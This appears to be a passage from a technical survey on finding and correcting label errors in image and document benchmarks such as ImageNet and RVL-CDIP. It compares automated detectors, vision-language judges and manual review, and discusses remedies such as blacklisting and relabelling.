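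This may partly explain why the method flagged only 2.7% of ImageNet's training images. Pleiss and colleagues attribute the low figure to careful annotation, but that is hard to reconcile with the 12% of validation labels that Volkov and colleagues found wrong, since ImageNet's builders collected the training and validation sets in much the same way.

A margin score also covers only items the network trains on. To check a test set, the auditor has to add its images to a training set or train on them separately.

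### Comparing an item with its neighbours

An auditor can avoid training a model by using an existing one that represents images and text as lists of numbers in the same space. CLIP, the best-known example, was trained on captioned images to place each image close to its own caption. If an image is far from its label in this space, the label may be wrong.

Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues (2025), in *LEMON*, add two comparisons with other items in the dataset. The score for an image is

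*s* = *d* + *β* × *s*ₙ + *γ* × *s*ₘ

where a higher score means that the label is more suspicious.

- *d* is the distance between the image and the text of its label.
- *s*ₙ starts from the images that look most similar, by default the nearest 30. It is the average distance between their labels and this image's label. With a fixed list of classes, the distance is 0 if two labels match and 1 if they don't.
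- *s*ₘ starts from the items whose labels are most similar to this one. It is the average distance between their images and this image.

The numbers *β* and *γ* set the weights of the two added terms, and both are 5 by default. Within each average, a neighbour counts for less if it is further away or if its own image and label match poorly, which may mean it is mislabelled too.

For a tiger labelled "tiger cat", *d* may be fairly low because the label contains the word "tiger". But the most similar images are mostly labelled "tiger", and most other images in the "tiger cat" class show house cats, so both added terms are high. If every image in a class showed the same wrong thing, both added terms could be low, and the score would depend on whether the image-text model represented the class name correctly.

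Zhang and colleagues tested the score on the two datasets from Jiang and colleagues that contain real errors from Google searches, and on a version of CIFAR-10 in which people mislabelled about 40% of the images. The table gives the area under the ROC curve as a percentage, which here is the chance that a wrong label gets a more suspicious score than a correct one.

| Method | CIFAR-10, human errors | Mini-ImageNet, web errors | Stanford Cars, web errors |
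|---|---|---|---|
| Confident learning | 89.6 | 59.5 | 60.7 |
| AUM | 98.3 | 83.1 | 70.4 |
| Distance between image and label only | 92.2 | 89.3 | 69.8 |
| LEMON, default settings | 97.7 | 89.5 | 72.6 |
| LEMON, tuned on checked items | 98.1 | 90.0 | 73.1 |

Every method did worse on web errors than on human errors, and on everyday objects the drop was largest for the methods that train a classifier. Confident learning was at a disadvantage because it supplied only yes-or-no flags here, which rank images coarsely. On Mini-ImageNet, using nearest neighbours barely improved on the simple distance between image and label. Neighbours helped more on Stanford Cars, but no method was good at finding pictures of the wrong car model.

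The researchers also tried LEMON on CC3M, a collection of 2.9 million captioned images from the web. They trained a CLIP model on the whole collection, used it to score every pair, and trained another model on the million least suspicious pairs. This model did slightly better than one trained on pairs selected by image-text distance alone. Both models did worse than one trained on the full collection, perhaps because the gain from cleaner captions didn't make up for losing almost two thirds of the data.

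LEMON assumes that the image-text model can identify the classes more accurately than the people and search engines that produced the labels. This is plausible for tigers and house cats. But CLIP was trained on web images and their accompanying text, and search engines rely on much the same text. If many web pages call young red foxes "kits", CLIP may give the label "kit fox" a high score for a photo of a young red fox.

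Correctly labelled but unusual items can also look suspicious because they have few close neighbours. Zhang and colleagues warn that automatic removal could discard rare concepts and images of minority groups, and they recommend having an expert check the flagged items.

### Auditing a model that has already memorised its labels

Sometimes an auditor receives only a finished model and its training data. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) show in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* that the model's predictions are then little help in finding wrong labels. In one version of CIFAR-10 with labeling errors made by people, 39.4% of the labels they checked were wrong. The model disagreed with 39.5% of the labels after two epochs of training, but with only 0.6% after 40 epochs.

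An alternative, the label-swap audit, uses gradients. A gradient lists how strongly and in which direction each of a network's internal numbers would have to change to make a given label more likely. Once the network has fitted a label, very little needs to change, so the gradient becomes tiny. But its pattern, meaning which numbers would change most, still carries information about the item.

For each item, the audit does the following:

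1. It calculates the gradient for the existing label in selected layers of the network, ignores the signs, and divides by the total so that only the pattern remains.
2. It averages the patterns of all items with the same label, which gives a typical pattern for each class.
3. It finds the other class whose typical pattern is closest to the item's.
4. It calculates the item's pattern again, as if the item carried the label of that other class.
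5. It measures how well each label fits, as the similarity between the item's pattern and the typical pattern of the class, minus the similarity to the closest rival class. It flags the item if the new label fits better than the old one.

The division in the first step lets the method work on a model that has memorised its labels. If the model gives the existing label a probability of *p*, the gradient is 1 − *p* times a term that determines its pattern. As *p* approaches 1, the gradient shrinks towards zero. Dividing by the total cancels 1 − *p* and leaves the pattern.

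A cat picture labelled "dog" has a pattern that comes partly from the picture and partly from the label. Its pattern therefore differs from those of both a typical dog and a typical cat until the audit changes the label to "cat".

The audit needs no extra training, no saved copies of the model from earlier in training and no set of correct labels. It checked 5,000 images in 14 to 27 seconds on one graphics card, while confident learning took about 23 minutes because it had to train four more models. The owner of private data can run the calculation and send an auditor only 2C + 4 numbers per item, where C is the number of classes.

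The share of items flagged also estimates the noise rate. It equals the true rate multiplied by recall and divided by precision. On memorised labels, the audit has higher precision than recall, so its estimate is usually too low. For the dataset with 39.4% wrong labels, the estimate was 28.9%. Over 11 noisy datasets, the audit's estimate averaged 74% of the true rate, compared with 93% for confident learning. However, a larger share of the audit's flags were correct.

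Label-swapping worked well on the kind of error that the AUM cutoff fails on. When Li and colleagues moved 40% of the labels in certain CIFAR-10 classes to a fixed similar class, label-swapping had an area under the ROC curve of 99.2%, against 91.9% for confident learning. It did worse on the real web labels of Food-101N, a collection of food photographs in which 18.4% of the labels are wrong. The area there was 87.6%, the lowest for that model on any of the 11 datasets.

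An automated audit derives the typical pattern of a class from the existing labels. If most pictures in a class show the same wrong thing, that becomes the typical pattern, and the few correct pictures will look out of place. The audit can also only propose other classes from the list, so it can't suggest a correct label for an item that fits none of them.

The method is less useful to an auditor who trains the model specifically for the audit. After two epochs, before the model had fitted many wrong labels, simpler measures separated right from wrong labels about as well as the method did.

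### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model can judge a label without training on the dataset or seeing any of its other images. *ACT as Human* (2025) gives a typical prompt, in which the model receives an image, a numbered list of classes and the number of the existing label, and must "decide whether the label of the given image is wrong". In one version the model can answer only yes or no, and in another it must first reason step by step.

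This is close to the question ImageNet's builders asked their workers, and it has a similar weakness, because a model may mark a merely plausible label as correct. Including the other classes in the prompt should help.

The alternative is to ask which classes are present and compare the answer with the label, which can also reveal missing labels. Pang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *When VLMs Meet Image Classification*, tried three ways of asking:

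- A separate yes-or-no question for each class takes 100 requests per image on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet's validation set it would take 50 million.
- Choosing from the full list takes one request per image, but the models missed more of the correct classes when the list was long. Some also got stuck repeating the same label.
- Choosing from shorter lists of 20 classes takes five requests per image on CIFAR-100 and would take 50 on ImageNet. On a trial of 100 CIFAR-100 images, the models still found more than 80% of the correct classes.

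Most short lists don't name anything in the picture, so the right answer is usually "none", but the models tended not to give it. When one was shown a porcupine and offered "reel", "radiator", "sunglass", "car mirror" and "tusks", it chose "reel". A model that does this is also bad at finding images that fit no class. Other mistakes included answering "snake" when the list had only particular kinds of snake, and adding "apple" to a picture of an oak tree.

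These were fairly small models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes. Vision-language judges can still miss many errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* tested two judges on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a classifier got them wrong. The error rate was 10% according to one annotator's labels, but the judges put it at only 4% and missed most of the errors.

Pang and colleagues combined the answers of four vision-language models with confident learning and other sources of labels. They weighted each source by its performance on 100 images from the dataset and penalized sources that named too many classes. On ImageNet, the best vision-language model scored 0.86 and confident learning scored 0.49. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they scored 0.59 and 0.99. These scores are rough because each dataset contributed only 100 images, but they suggest that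 a general-purpose model is more useful for varied photographs and a specially trained classifier for narrow tasks.

Judging labels with a vision-language model depends on the model interpreting each class name as the benchmark defines it. A model given only the word "sunglass" will probably accept a picture of sunglasses, which the WordNet definition excludes. The auditor can add the definition to the prompt, but first has to decide whether the definition or the pictures should define the class.

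### Choosing a detector

The choice of detection method depends partly on whether the auditor has the original training data, a finished model or just the test images. For a web-harvested benchmark, it also makes sense to combine a classifier trained on results from the same search queries with a model that learned the classes some other way.

| Method | Data and models needed | Computing | Noise rate | Items that fit no class |
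|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident learning | Labelled items to train on, or a classifier that has not seen the suspect items | Typically four training runs, or one set of predictions from an existing model | Yes, but it varies with the classifier | Can flag some, but the noise table may leave them out |
| AUM | Suspect items must be part of the training data | About one ordinary training run | Only as the share of items below the cutoff | Can flag some, without suggesting a label |
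| LEMON | The dataset and an existing image-text model; a few hundred checked items help with tuning | No training; one pass over the data and a search for neighbours | No, only a ranking | Can flag them, since an image can be far from its label without being close to another |
| Label-swap audit | A finished model and the items it trained on | Seconds to minutes | Yes, usually too low if the model has memorised its labels | May flag some, but always suggests a listed class |
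| Vision-language judging | The images, the class list and preferably definitions | No training; from one request per image to one per class | Only after correcting for the judge's mistakes | Yes, if "none" is an allowed answer and the model is willing to use it |

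## Automated detection compared with manual review

Most studies that compare detectors with human reviewers report how many of the flagged labels are wrong, but only a few also report how many of the wrong labels in the dataset the detector finds.

### Ten test sets checked by crowd workers

Northcutt and colleagues made the first large comparison by running confident learning on ten widely used test sets and having five crowd workers check each flagged item. The workers saw the item beside clear examples of its existing class and of the class the model predicted, and said whether it belonged to the first, the second, both or neither. A flag counted as confirmed unless at least three workers chose the existing label alone. For QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews, which had hundreds of thousands of flags or more, the workers checked only a random sample.

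| Test set | Contents | Flags checked | Flags confirmed | Error rate, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 100 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | 275 | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs | 2,235 | 26% | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 2,360 | 19% | 1.54% |
| ImageNet (validation) | Photographs | 5,440 | 54% | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | Doodles | 2,500 | 75% | 10.12% |
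| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 93 | 88% | 1.09% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 1,310 | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 1,000 | 73% | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 307 | 90% | 1.35% |

Across the datasets, the workers confirmed an average of 51% of the flags, and the label error rate averaged 3.3%. The share of flags confirmed varies so much that the average is a poor guide to any one dataset. It was low for the two cleanest image sets, perhaps because a model will flag many unusual but correctly labeled images in any collection. But 20news is also fairly clean, and the workers confirmed nearly all of its flags.

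Some of the rejected flags were on unusual pictures whose labels were correct. One photograph labelled as an airplane shows the view from inside the cockpit, and one labelled as a sewing machine shows only a small part of an old machine.

Each error rate is a lower bound because it excludes any errors the detector missed, so a weaker detector would give a lower rate for the same test set.

### What the detector missed in ImageNet

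For ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues also had experts review images the detector had not flagged. The experts took one flagged and one unflagged image at random from each class, for a total of 1,934 because 66 classes had no flagged images. At least two experts judged each image, looking up any class they didn't know. They agreed on 77% of the images and settled the rest together. The experts spent 67 seconds per image, compared with five seconds for the crowd workers.

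| Images and reviewers | All errors | Only the suggested class is right | Both classes are right | Neither is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, crowd workers | 42.2% | 24.7% | 11.1% | 6.4% |
| Flagged, experts | 41.4% | 17.7% | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| Not flagged, experts | 16.0% | 3.2% | 9.1% | 3.7% |

(The workers' figure is lower here than the 54% above because taking one flag per class gives classes with few flags as much weight as classes with many.)

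Flagged images were 2.6 times as likely to be mislabeled as unflagged ones, so the detector clearly did better than chance. But at an error rate of 16%, the 44,560 images it passed contain about 7,100 errors, compared with the 2,916 that the workers confirmed among the flagged images. By this count, the detector found about 29% of the errors, and ImageNet's error rate is close to 20%. This must be where the 20% that Kisel and colleagues attribute to the study comes from.

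In more than half of the errors among the unflagged images, both classes are right, so the label is incomplete rather than wrong. If we exclude these images and those on which the workers reached no majority, the detector found roughly 1,700 of 4,800 wrong labels, or 36%. The error rate is then just under 10%, fairly close to the 11.1% that *Hard or Mislabeled?* calculates from the full relabelling by Volkov and colleagues, excluding images that the annotators were unsure about.

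The crowd workers and the experts found almost the same number of bad labels among those flagged, but they disagreed more about how to correct them. Workers accepted the model's suggestion for a quarter of the images, while the experts more often concluded that neither the original label nor the suggested one fitted. An auditor could reasonably let crowd workers confirm that a label is bad, but should be more careful about letting them choose its replacement from two options.

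### A document benchmark with every label reviewed

The best measurement of detector recall comes from RVL-CDIP, a benchmark that was not built by web search. It contains 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, such as "letter", "memo" and "invoice". *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) explains that the pages come from an archive of about seven million documents released through litigation against American tobacco companies. Library staff probably assigned the categories.

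The benchmark's errors are still informative here because an archive's category tag works much like a search query. The benchmark's builders reused tags that had been assigned for another purpose, so any confusion in the tags affects both the training and test pages. The builders also published no definitions of the categories.

Larson and Leach wrote definitions of the categories, starting from a review of 16,000 pages. Seven volunteer undergraduates then spent about two years checking all 400,000 labels, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each. The project lead reviewed every "no" and "unsure" and a sample of the "yes" answers. They found errors in 10.5% of the labels: 5.2% of the pages fitted no category, 3.8% belonged in a different one, and 1.5% fitted several.

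These errors were systematic. Nearly a third of the pages labelled "letter" had a label error, compared with 1.5% of those labelled "resume". When the team could assign a new category to a mislabelled "letter", they chose "memo" 84% of the time.

The researchers then ran confident learning on the 40,000 test pages, using eleven models trained on the original labels. The manual review had found a wrong or uncertain label on 11.8% of these pages. The table shows four of the models.

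| Model | Accuracy on original labels | Estimated error rate | Flags that were right | Wrong labels found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet (image) | 88.7% | 3.4% | 44.9% | 16.4% |
| VGG-16 (image) | 91.3% | 6.0% | 42.6% | 22.8% |
| RoBERTa (text) | 92.5% | 4.8% | 51.2% | 22.1% |
| LayoutLMv3 (image, text and layout) | 94.8% | 2.0% | 57.1% | 10.5% |

Across all eleven models, the estimated error rate ranged from 2.0% to 6.0%, and the tool flagged between 10.5% and 22.8% of the wrong labels. About half the flags were correct, much as in ImageNet, so an auditor who checked only the flagged labels could not have known that the tool missed at least three quarters of the errors.

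LayoutLMv3, the most accurate model, found the fewest label errors. Accuracy is measured against the original labels, so a model that has learned to repeat their errors, such as classifying certain memos as letters, is scored as correct on those documents and does not flag them.

One recurring page, which reads "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE", belongs to no category, but most copies are labeled "advertisement". The test set has 54 copies, 43 with that label and 11 with others. All 45 classifiers that the team trained on the original labels predict "advertisement" for all 54. A detector that compares labels with these predictions would miss the 43 errors and suggest another wrong label for the other 11.

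A simpler rule, flagging every page where the model's prediction differs from the label, found more of the wrong labels than confident learning did, at 23.5% to 38.4%. Its flags were correct only slightly less often, at 38.3% to 53.3%. Confident learning stops flagging pages too early when it underestimates the number of wrong labels.

The manual review is also imperfect. The team's reviewers had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.74 on 1,500 pages, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The team acknowledges in its definitions that the line between letters and memos is often unclear, so some of the apparent missed errors may be pages where the archive followed a different convention. I would not expect this to account for a gap of two to six times, though, since about half of all the errors the team found were pages that fitted no category.

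### Two worked cases

Two ImageNet classes show how confident learning can miss a systematic error completely or find only part of it.

Suppose that every kayak in a dataset is labeled "canoe" and no kayak class exists. A model trained on these labels learns to classify kayaks as canoes, giving each one a probability of, say, 0.95 for "canoe". The threshold for the class is the average of these probabilities, so it is also 0.95. No other class has a probability near its own threshold. The margin between "canoe" and the next class is at least 0.90, so the kayaks' labels rank among the most trustworthy in the set. The method flags none of them and estimates an error rate of zero.

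ImageNet's real "canoe" class is close to this case, though its training images also include canoes. The "black-footed ferret" class is close too, because Luccioni and Rolnick found mostly domestic ferrets in it, and domestic ferrets have no class of their own. The ladybirds in "leaf beetle" should be easier to detect, because ImageNet has a "ladybug" class with correctly labelled pictures.

The second case is tigers mislabeled "tiger cat". The estimate by Kisel and colleagues implies that 309 of the roughly 1,300 training images in that class show tigers. Another 1,300 tiger images are correctly labeled "tiger". If the two groups look alike, an ideal model gives any tiger a probability of 1,300/1,609, or 0.81, for "tiger" and 0.19 for "tiger cat".

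The threshold for "tiger" is then also 0.81. Every mislabelled tiger scores almost exactly that, so tiny differences between pictures determine which ones the method counts.

This example assumes for simplicity that the model is certain about the 991 remaining cats. If half of the mislabelled tigers reach the threshold, the method counts about 155 tigers and 991 cats, scales these counts up to a total of 1,300, and estimates about 175 wrong labels. It flags that many and finds 57% of the mislabelled tigers. It flags about 40 if only a tenth of them reach the threshold, and about 285 if nine tenths do.

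All of these flags would be correct, so precision would be 100% in each case. The unflagged tigers would come next in the ranking, since their margin is −0.62 and a cat's is close to 1. An auditor would find them by reading past the cutoff or by opening the whole class after seeing the first few tigers.

### Looking for groups within a class

Other tools look for groups of pictures within a class, without checking whether a model disagrees with the label. *ChannelExplorer* (2025) describes a program that displays which parts of a network respond to each image. For 50 "tiger cat" images, the later layers showed two patterns of response, one for cats and one for tigers.

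*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) groups images by the features that a network relied on for its prediction. This also turned up the tigers, along with several mix-ups that the paper traces to ambiguous keyword searches:

- butterflies called leopard lacewings in "lacewing", a different kind of insect
- cars and buses in "passenger car", which means a railway carriage
- "blue lynx" ragdoll cats in "lynx"

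Grouping can expose a second meaning even after the network has learned to give both kinds of picture the same label, the case in which confident learning is weakest. It doesn't help when a class contains only kayaks, because the pictures form a single group. A person also has to look at the groups and recognise what is in them, and neither paper measures what share of errors this would find.

### Vision-language judges against human labels

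A vision-language model doesn't have to learn its classes from the benchmark's labels, so it might catch errors that a classifier trained on those labels misses. *Hard or Mislabeled?* tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol as judges. Each received an image with its label and up to four other classes suggested by classifiers, all with dictionary definitions. A label counted as wrong only if both judges rejected it.

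The table gives the judges' scores against the relabelling by Volkov and colleagues. For ImageNet-A, the reference is one human annotator's labels. The last two columns give scores for ReaL, the relabelling by Beyer and colleagues, computed the same way.

| Images | Labels wrong | Judges: flags right | Judges: errors found | ReaL: flags right | ReaL: errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ImageNet images | 11.0% | 68% | 47% | 36% | 56% |
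| Images that eight classifiers all got wrong | 50.7% | 83% | 66% | 69% | 82% |
| ImageNet-A | 10% | 33% | 7% | – | – |

On random images, the judges found about half of the wrong labels. This was much better than confident learning did on RVL-CDIP, though the data were different. The judges also raised fewer false alarms than ReaL, a manual relabelling.

That comparison is a little unfair to the people, because it counts images that ReaL left unlabelled as errors. The reference annotators had also seen suggestions from vision-language models, which may have pulled their labels towards those such models tend to give. Still, the two human relabellings differ a lot. The original label is wrong according to both for 3,008 images, and according to only one for another 6,850. The number of errors a detector finds therefore depends heavily on which list of errors is used.

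The ImageNet-A result is the most worrying. The judges estimated a label error rate of 4.0% from a sample of 600 images. The annotator labelled 200 of these images without seeing the judges' answers and could decide on 140. The labels on 14 of those were wrong, and the judges had caught one of these errors.

The annotator also made mistakes, accepting 4 of 14 wrong labels on test images with known answers. The annotator rejected no correct labels, so the true error rate is probably higher than 10%. The rate would be 7% if all 60 undecided images are labeled correctly and 37% if all are labeled incorrectly. Because there were only 14 errors to find, the 95% interval for the judges' recall runs from about 1% to 31%. Even 31% is well below their recall on ordinary ImageNet images.

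The judges' error rates on ImageNet images did not predict their mistakes on ImageNet-A. Using those rates to correct the 4.0% figure gives between 0% and 3%, but Volkov and colleagues had already shown that at least 5.8% of ImageNet-A's labels are wrong.

The two judges rejected 4.0% of the labels under a rule that both had to object. If one objection had been enough, they would have rejected 15.8%. An auditor who plans to check every flag by hand might prefer the looser rule.

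### GPT-4o and the second look

Kisel and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to check human corrections of ImageNet labels. Their annotators had relabelled 31,250 images and rejected the original label for 2,972, not counting images that fit no class. For about half of these 2,972, GPT-4o gave a valid answer that differed from the annotators' new labels.

Annotators then looked at the images again. For each image, they saw GPT-4o's answer, the first annotators' answer, the original label, and the prediction of another model, SigLIP 2. The four answers appeared in random order, and the annotators didn't know the source of each. The table covers the disputed images.

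| Result of the second look | One label after the first pass | Several labels after the first pass |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators accepted GPT-4o's answer, alone or with earlier labels | 52.6% | 49.5% |
| They kept at least some earlier labels and added nothing from GPT-4o | 30.9% | 47.5% |
| All the first-pass labels turned out to be wrong | 50.6% | 8.7% |

The last row overlaps with the first, and it gives reason not to treat manual corrections as final. Trained annotators decided that ImageNet's labels for these images were wrong, but in half of the disputed single-label cases they replaced one wrong label with another. They made this mistake on about 500 images, roughly a quarter of all their single-label corrections.

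These results don't show that GPT-4o is a better labeller than people. The study selected images that were already hard and in dispute, and people made the final decision. It had no comparison group of annotators who took a second look without seeing the model's answer, so some of the improvement may come from looking twice. It also can't reveal mistakes that the model and the annotators shared, because those images were never in dispute.

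### Missing objects in detection benchmarks

An object detection model has to draw a box around every object in a picture and name it, so the most common label error is an object with no box. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) re-annotated all or part of four benchmarks: COCO and Pascal VOC, which show everyday scenes, and KITTI and Cityscapes, which show streets. At least eleven people judged the class of each object. The team then tested how well several automated methods find the real errors in the original labels.

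All the methods in the table start from the predictions of one model, Grounding DINO. The simplest sends a reviewer every predicted box that has no match in the original labels. The next ranks those boxes by the model's confidence. Other researchers designed ObjectLab and MetaDetect to find label errors. Each cell gives the share of flags that were right, then the share of errors found.

| Benchmark | Every unmatched box | Ranked by confidence | ObjectLab | MetaDetect |
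|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 2% / 98% | 38% / 51% | 35% / 28% | 30% / 33% |
| Pascal VOC | 0.4% / 100% | 37% / 54% | 29% / 23% | 43% / 31% |
| KITTI | 2% / 100% | 57% / 62% | 41% / 34% | 51% / 16% |
| Cityscapes | 1.5% / 100% | 28% / 44% | 24% / 39% | 24% / 34% |

Checking every unmatched box finds nearly all the label errors, but at least 98% of the checks find no error. Ranking by confidence gave the best balance between errors found and checking effort on all four benchmarks. A third dedicated method, which looks for labels that a model fits badly, also did worse than this simple ranking, though it had to use a different model.

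Earlier studies had mostly tested such methods on errors that researchers added artificially, and the methods did well on those errors. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that success on artificial errors is weak evidence of success on real ones. This is consistent with the RVL-CDIP result, where the simplest rule also found more errors than the purpose-built one.

The figures slightly overstate the performance of every method that uses a cutoff, because the team used the correct answers to choose each cutoff. But the new labels still miss 4% to 12% of visible objects, so some flags counted as false alarms may be correct. The study also provides little evidence about wrong class names, which made up less than 1% of the labels in three of the benchmarks and 2.6% in KITTI.

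### Dividing the work

In these studies, detectors worked much better for choosing which labels a person should check first than for measuring an error rate. The RVL-CDIP test set, for example, has 4,719 wrong or unsure labels. An auditor who reviewed that many pages at random would find about 560 of them, or 12% of the pages reviewed. Among the 4,719 pages that confident learning ranks as most suspicious, 34.5% to 40.0% have a wrong or unsure label, depending on the model, which is about three times as many.

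The auditor still wouldn't know how many bad labels remained. Suppose the ranked review finds 1,790 bad labels, and the auditor then draws another 1,000 pages at random from the 35,281 not yet reviewed. About 83 of the 1,000 should have a bad label. Combined with the 1,790 already found, this gives a 95% interval of roughly 10.4% to 13.5% for the share of bad labels in the whole test set, which contains the true 11.8%. The tool's estimate was at most 6.0%.

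Random samples have given a close estimate of this benchmark's label error rate before. Larson and Leach once sampled 1,000 training pages from each category and estimated that 9.8% of labels were wrong or incomplete. The full review of the training pages later found 10.45%. Larson and Leach suspect that people notice more borderline pages when they review a whole category, and some patterns only appear that way. Press releases, for instance, turned out to be split between "news article" and "presentation".

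People who know the class should make the final decision, and a team can save their time by sending them only the disputed items. For ImageNetV2, Anzaku and colleagues sent more experienced annotators every image whose two annotators disagreed or left out the original label. The more experienced annotators still had to review 6,425 of the 10,000 images, nearly two thirds of the set.

Sending only disputed images to an expert still misses some errors. If two annotators both mistake a kayak for a canoe, they agree with each other and with the original label, so no expert sees the image. The random sample therefore has to include some images on which everyone agreed, and someone who can tell a kayak from a canoe has to check them.

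## Blacklisting, relabelling or accepting several answers

An auditor who has confirmed a label error still has to decide what to do about it. There are six main remedies.

| Remedy | What it repairs | What it costs | Comparison with old scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the item out | Wrong labels, including those on images that fit no class | A smaller test with a different mix of images | Possible if someone rescores the old predictions |
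| Correct the label | Wrong labels, if the right class is on the list | Reviewers' time; classes of unequal size | As above |
| Accept every class present | Missing labels | Relabelling every image; an easier test | As above |
| Merge classes | Two names for the same thing | Any real difference between the two classes | As above |
| Drop a class | A class whose images mostly show something else | Any measurement of that class | As above, with a rule for models that still give the dropped class as an answer |
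| Withdraw the dataset | Harmful content, or faults too widespread to fix | Nobody can properly repeat or check earlier results | Old scores remain in print, but no new ones join them |

Every remedy except withdrawal changes only the list of images or the answers that count as right, so anyone who has saved a model's predictions can rescore them without running the model again. The published score is not enough, because if a paper reports 80% accuracy on ImageNet, readers can't tell which 10,000 of the 50,000 images the model got wrong.

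### How each remedy changes the test

Leaving items out is the simplest remedy, but it changes the balance of the test. The ecologists who checked ImageNet's wild animals rejected 27% of the reptile labels and 7% of the bird labels. Deleting all of those images would make birds count for more in the overall score and reptiles for less. Averaging the accuracy of each class would restore the balance, but a class with two images left would then count as much as one with 50.

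Correcting the label keeps the image in the test but moves it to another class, so "tiger cat" shrinks and "tiger" grows. The new label needs as much checking as the old one, and for nearly a third of the wrong labels in ReImageNet, no class on the list fits the image.

ReaL and ReImageNet deal with pictures of several objects by allowing every class present as an answer. The ImageNet competition avoided relabelling by having each entry give five class labels per image. ImageNet (2014) explains that this was meant to protect a model that named an object missing from the official labels. But allowing five guesses also hides wrong labels. If a tiger is labelled "tiger cat", a model that guesses "tiger" first and "tiger cat" second gets full credit, so the error doesn't affect its score.

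A list of accepted answers is stricter, but it still makes the test easier. Any of five names would count for the photograph of a computer mouse that also shows four other ImageNet classes. A model could do well by naming the easiest object in each picture, and this image would no longer test whether it can recognise a mouse. The auditor could instead ask models for all five names, but could then make little use of old predictions that give one answer per image.

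Merging suits pairs like "laptop" and "notebook computer". In an automated clean-up of ImageNet, Kertész moved all the images of one class into the other and put a single black picture in the empty class, so the list still had 1,000 classes and software written for the original could use the new models. An auditor who copies this should keep the black pictures out of the test set. Kertész puts the affected images at about 0.04% of the dataset, which must be an error, because a single class makes up about 0.1%. The figure may be the fraction 0.04, or 4%, with a percent sign added by mistake.

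Some classes have too few correct images to be usable. Luccioni and Rolnick found that 49 of the 50 "black-footed ferret" images (98%) were mislabelled. If the auditor deletes those 49, only one image remains, and a model's accuracy on the class can only be 0% or 100%. It makes more sense to drop the class, or to rename it if most of the images show the same other thing.

After dropping a class, the auditor needs a rule for models that still predict it. A model might answer "black-footed ferret" for a picture of a polecat. The auditor can mark this wrong or take the model's next guess instead. Taking the next guess can only raise the score, but it requires the model's ranking of the classes, which researchers don't always save.

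### The ImageNet blacklist

The software kit for the 2014 ImageNet competition included a list of 1,762 "blacklisted" validation images. The blog post *Cleaning the Imagenet Dataset, collected notes* describes them as images whose bounding boxes, or perhaps labels, were too ambiguous or wrong. Bounding boxes, the rectangles drawn around objects, matter for localisation, where a model has to predict an object's position, but not for classification, where it only has to predict the object's label.

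The organisers' paper on the competition supports the first reading. They write that they had discarded 3.5% of the images from the localisation task since 2012, because nobody could sensibly draw a box around every object. Their examples are a bunch of bananas and a carton of apples, which they describe as easy to classify. The 1,762 images are 3.5% of 50,000, so this is almost certainly the same list.

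The list was easy to misread because, in 2014, classification and localisation used the same images and entries, which the organisers scored in two ways. According to the blog post, the file name also suggested that the list applied to both tasks.

Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, used the blacklist for classification. They tested their new network, Inception-v3, on the 48,238 images that were not on the list, citing the organisers' paper as the reason. They disclosed this and reported that the top-1 error was around 0.2 percentage points higher on all 50,000 images. The top-5 error, the share of images whose label is not among the model's five best guesses, was about 0.1 points higher.

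Two months later, *Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections on Learning* (2016) explained that this had been a mistake. The team had again left out about 1,700 images while tracking its new networks, and learned only afterwards that the omission was meant for localisation. The team now estimated that leaving them out lowered top-1 error by about 0.3 points and top-5 error by about 0.15 points. It kept the comparison between its own networks, because all had the same advantage, and reran its most important tests on the full set.

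In the conference version, Szegedy, Ioffe and colleagues (2017) state under each table which images they used, so readers can compare Inception-v3's results on both sets. The model made its predictions from several cropped versions of each image.

| Inception-v3 test | Top-1 error, 48,238 images | Top-1 error, 50,000 images | Top-5 error, 48,238 images | Top-5 error, 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
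| One network, 12 crops | 19.47% | 19.8% | 4.48% | 4.6% |
| One network, 144 crops | 18.77% | 18.9% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| Four networks, 144 crops | 17.2% | 17.3% | 3.46% | 3.6% |

The differences are small, but so are many differences between models. On the reduced set, Inception-v4 had a top-1 error of 20.0% and the related Inception-ResNet-v2 had 19.9%. If the team had tested one on the reduced set and the other on the full set, the change of images would have affected the gap between their scores more than the change of network.

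The blog post describes running into this problem when comparing results on all 50,000 images with published scores that excluded the blacklisted images. The gap was about 0.3 points of top-1 accuracy. The post advises using all 50,000 images for classification and checking that everyone else did too.

The size of the gap also shows that not all the blacklisted labels were wrong. If all 1,762 had been, a good model would have failed on nearly all of those images, and adding them back would have raised Inception-v3's error by about 2.8 points instead of 0.2. The actual rise implies that the model's answer differed from the official label on about 27% of the blacklisted images, compared with 21% of the rest, so the blacklisted images were somewhat harder than average.

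### Deleting flagged items without reviewing them

People who had looked at the images compiled the blacklist. An auditor who instead deletes everything a detector flags can distort scores much more, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a test has 1,000 items and 60 of them are mislabelled. A model gets 90% of the 940 correctly labelled items right and none of the other 60, so it has 846 right answers. A detector flags 80 items, of which 40 are mislabelled and 40 are correctly labelled but hard enough that the model gets them all wrong.

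| Items deleted | Items left | Right answers left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 846 | 84.6% |
| The 40 confirmed errors | 960 | 846 | 88.1% |
| All 60 wrong labels | 940 | 846 | 90.0% |
| All 80 flagged items | 920 | 846 | 92.0% |

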